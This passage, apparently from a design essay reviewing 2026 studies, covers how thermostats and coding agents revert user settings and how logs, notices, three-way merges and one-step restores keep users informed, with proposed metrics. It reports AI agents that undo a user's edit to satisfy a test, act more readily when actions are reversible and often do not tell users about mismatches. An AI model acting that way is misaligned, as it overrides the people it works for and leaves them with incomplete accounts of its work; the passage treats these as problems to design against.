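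Some practitioners also found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product adapted cautiously. Reversions are also hard to detect in one session, because a product can pass a one-hour test and undo the tester's settings the following week.

### Showing and undoing an agent's changes

In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned diffs, which compare two versions of code, into maps showing which parts of a program an agent had added, changed or removed. Twelve developers used the maps on their own projects for a week. The maps helped them see whether changes stayed within the request and notice unexpected side effects. The researchers recommend showing such maps when a developer is evaluating a change, rather than continuously.

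All twelve developers used the tool, so the study has no comparison group. A map of a program's main parts also wouldn't show a timeout going from 60 back to 30. Detecting that change requires a line-by-line history that includes uncommitted edits.

The history should also record where each change came from. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a writing tool that links each passage to the request behind it and also records manual changes. One of its three users traced a puzzling passage to a vague earlier instruction, which had also led the agent to change another file. In *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026), a home-automation agent logs the data it examined in each run, its decisions and reasons, and any settings it changed. The only person who tried it was one of its developers, so it offers an example of what to record but no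 evidence that people read such logs.

Users need a notice of changes even when they can undo them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that could fit two records, such as two flight reservations under the same name. When 13 older agents could undo their actions, those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when a search displayed one record but gave a count of two, and 11 of these told the user about the mismatch in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The surrounding software should therefore generate the notice, so that users learn of the change even if the model doesn't mention it.

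Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit four test files and later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later change every time. A *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the later change was on the same line as the agent's edit, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could decide. In a test with Git, a command meant to undo the agent's commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

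The software also has to record every change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with a single undo command, whose operation log includes only changes made through the agent's own file tools. Such a log would miss a user's edit that the agent erased with `git reset --hard`, so the agent also takes a snapshot at each step that modifies files. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) adds titles to saved versions and lets the user compare one with the current state before restoring it.

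### A worked design

One design can combine these findings and cover two cases. In the first, a resident sets the living room to 72°F at 6 p.m., and the electricity company plans to lower the temperature at 8. In the second, a user changes a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds at 10:01. The agent reads the edit but plans to change it back because a test requires 30.

| Step | Thermostat | Coding agent |
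|---|---|---|
| Message at the override | "You set the living room to 72°F until 10 p.m. Schedule unchanged." Options: change the end time, use every evening | In a side panel: "Your edit: timeout 30 → 60. This file only, until you change it. No rule saved." |
| Notice before the reversion | "At 8 p.m. your electricity company will lower 72°F to 68°F until 10 p.m." Option: keep 72°F | "This would replace your timeout of 60 with 30. Agent's reason: a test expects 30." Options: keep 60, allow 30 |
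| Log entry | "8 p.m.: 72°F → 68°F until 10 p.m. Changed by electricity company. Replaced setting made at the dial at 6 p.m. Nothing learned." | "10:04: timeout 60 → 30 until someone changes it. Changed by agent with your approval. Replaced your edit of 10:01. No rule saved." |
| One-step restore | Returns to 72°F until 10 p.m. and leaves the electricity company's event | Returns the timeout to 60 and protects it for the rest of the task |

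If the resident ignores the options in the first message, the override still ends at 10 p.m. and counts as one piece of evidence about the schedule. The coding agent lists edits in a side panel because programmers save files too often for a pop-up each time.

The thermostat shows its notice on its wall display as well as on the phone, so that a babysitter can see it. If an override is ending at the time given in the first message, a countdown on the display is enough. Phone alerts are for unexpected changes, such as those made by the electricity company. If nobody responds, the temperature falls as planned, except in homes where someone's health depends on the warmth.

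The coding agent should interrupt the user only if its next change would replace something the user wrote. If its copy of the file is merely out of date, a version check is enough. If the user doesn't respond to a notice, the agent leaves the timeout at 60, continues with unrelated work and reports the failing test.

Software should write the log from the actual changes and label the agent's reason for a change as the agent's explanation, because it may be wrong. The thermostat's log lists a change as made "at the dial" without naming the person, since a detailed record would let members of a household monitor one another. The drawback is that a resident can't always tell whether a partner made the change.

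When a user restores a value, the system also has to stop whatever changed it from changing it again. If the home stayed in the electricity company's event, the program could lower the temperature again minutes later. A coding agent that encountered the same failing test could change the timeout back to 30. The coding tool should use a three-way merge and show both values if someone has edited the timeout again since. If the user restores 72°F after 10 p.m., the thermostat should prompt for a new end time, because the original override would have ended by then.

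### Measuring whether the design works

The most direct measure is the share of overrides that the system reverses without notice. Suppose people make 200 overrides and the system later reverses 120 of them, 30 without notice. Silent reversions make up 15% of overrides and 25% of reversions. Developers should report both figures, since the first can fall just because people end more overrides themselves. A reversion counts as notified if the user had already seen when the override would end, but not if the only notice is a message in an unopened inbox.

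Repeat corrections show whether people have to redo their work. For a thermostat, a repeat correction could be a similar change made at about the same time of day within a week of a reversion. For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers a starting point because it labels how each user message responds to the agent's previous work, using categories such as "corrected", "reverted" and "repeated". Comparing these labels with the change log would show which repeats followed a reversion.

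Counting repeats across sessions is important. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a participant said that a companion agent understood a correction immediately but "later it would forget again." A test limited to the first conversation would have counted that correction as a success.

Users may also repeat a correction less often because they have given up or haven't noticed the reversion, so developers need to measure how long users take to notice. Logs record only users' actions, and asking people about a setting draws their attention to it. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking one random group an hour after a reversion, another after a day and a third after a week. Each person would say which setting they thought was active before seeing the real one. If 30% knew about the reversion after an hour, 45% after a day and 60% after a week,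 the median time to notice would be between a day and a week. An average would be misleading because some people never notice.

Teams should report these measures alongside the number of notices per week and the share that people dismiss unread. Otherwise, a product could bring its count of silent reversions to zero by sending a message about every change, even if people ignored the messages. A fair trial would randomly assign users to the old or new design and run for at least several weeks, since Liz's problem lasted about two months.
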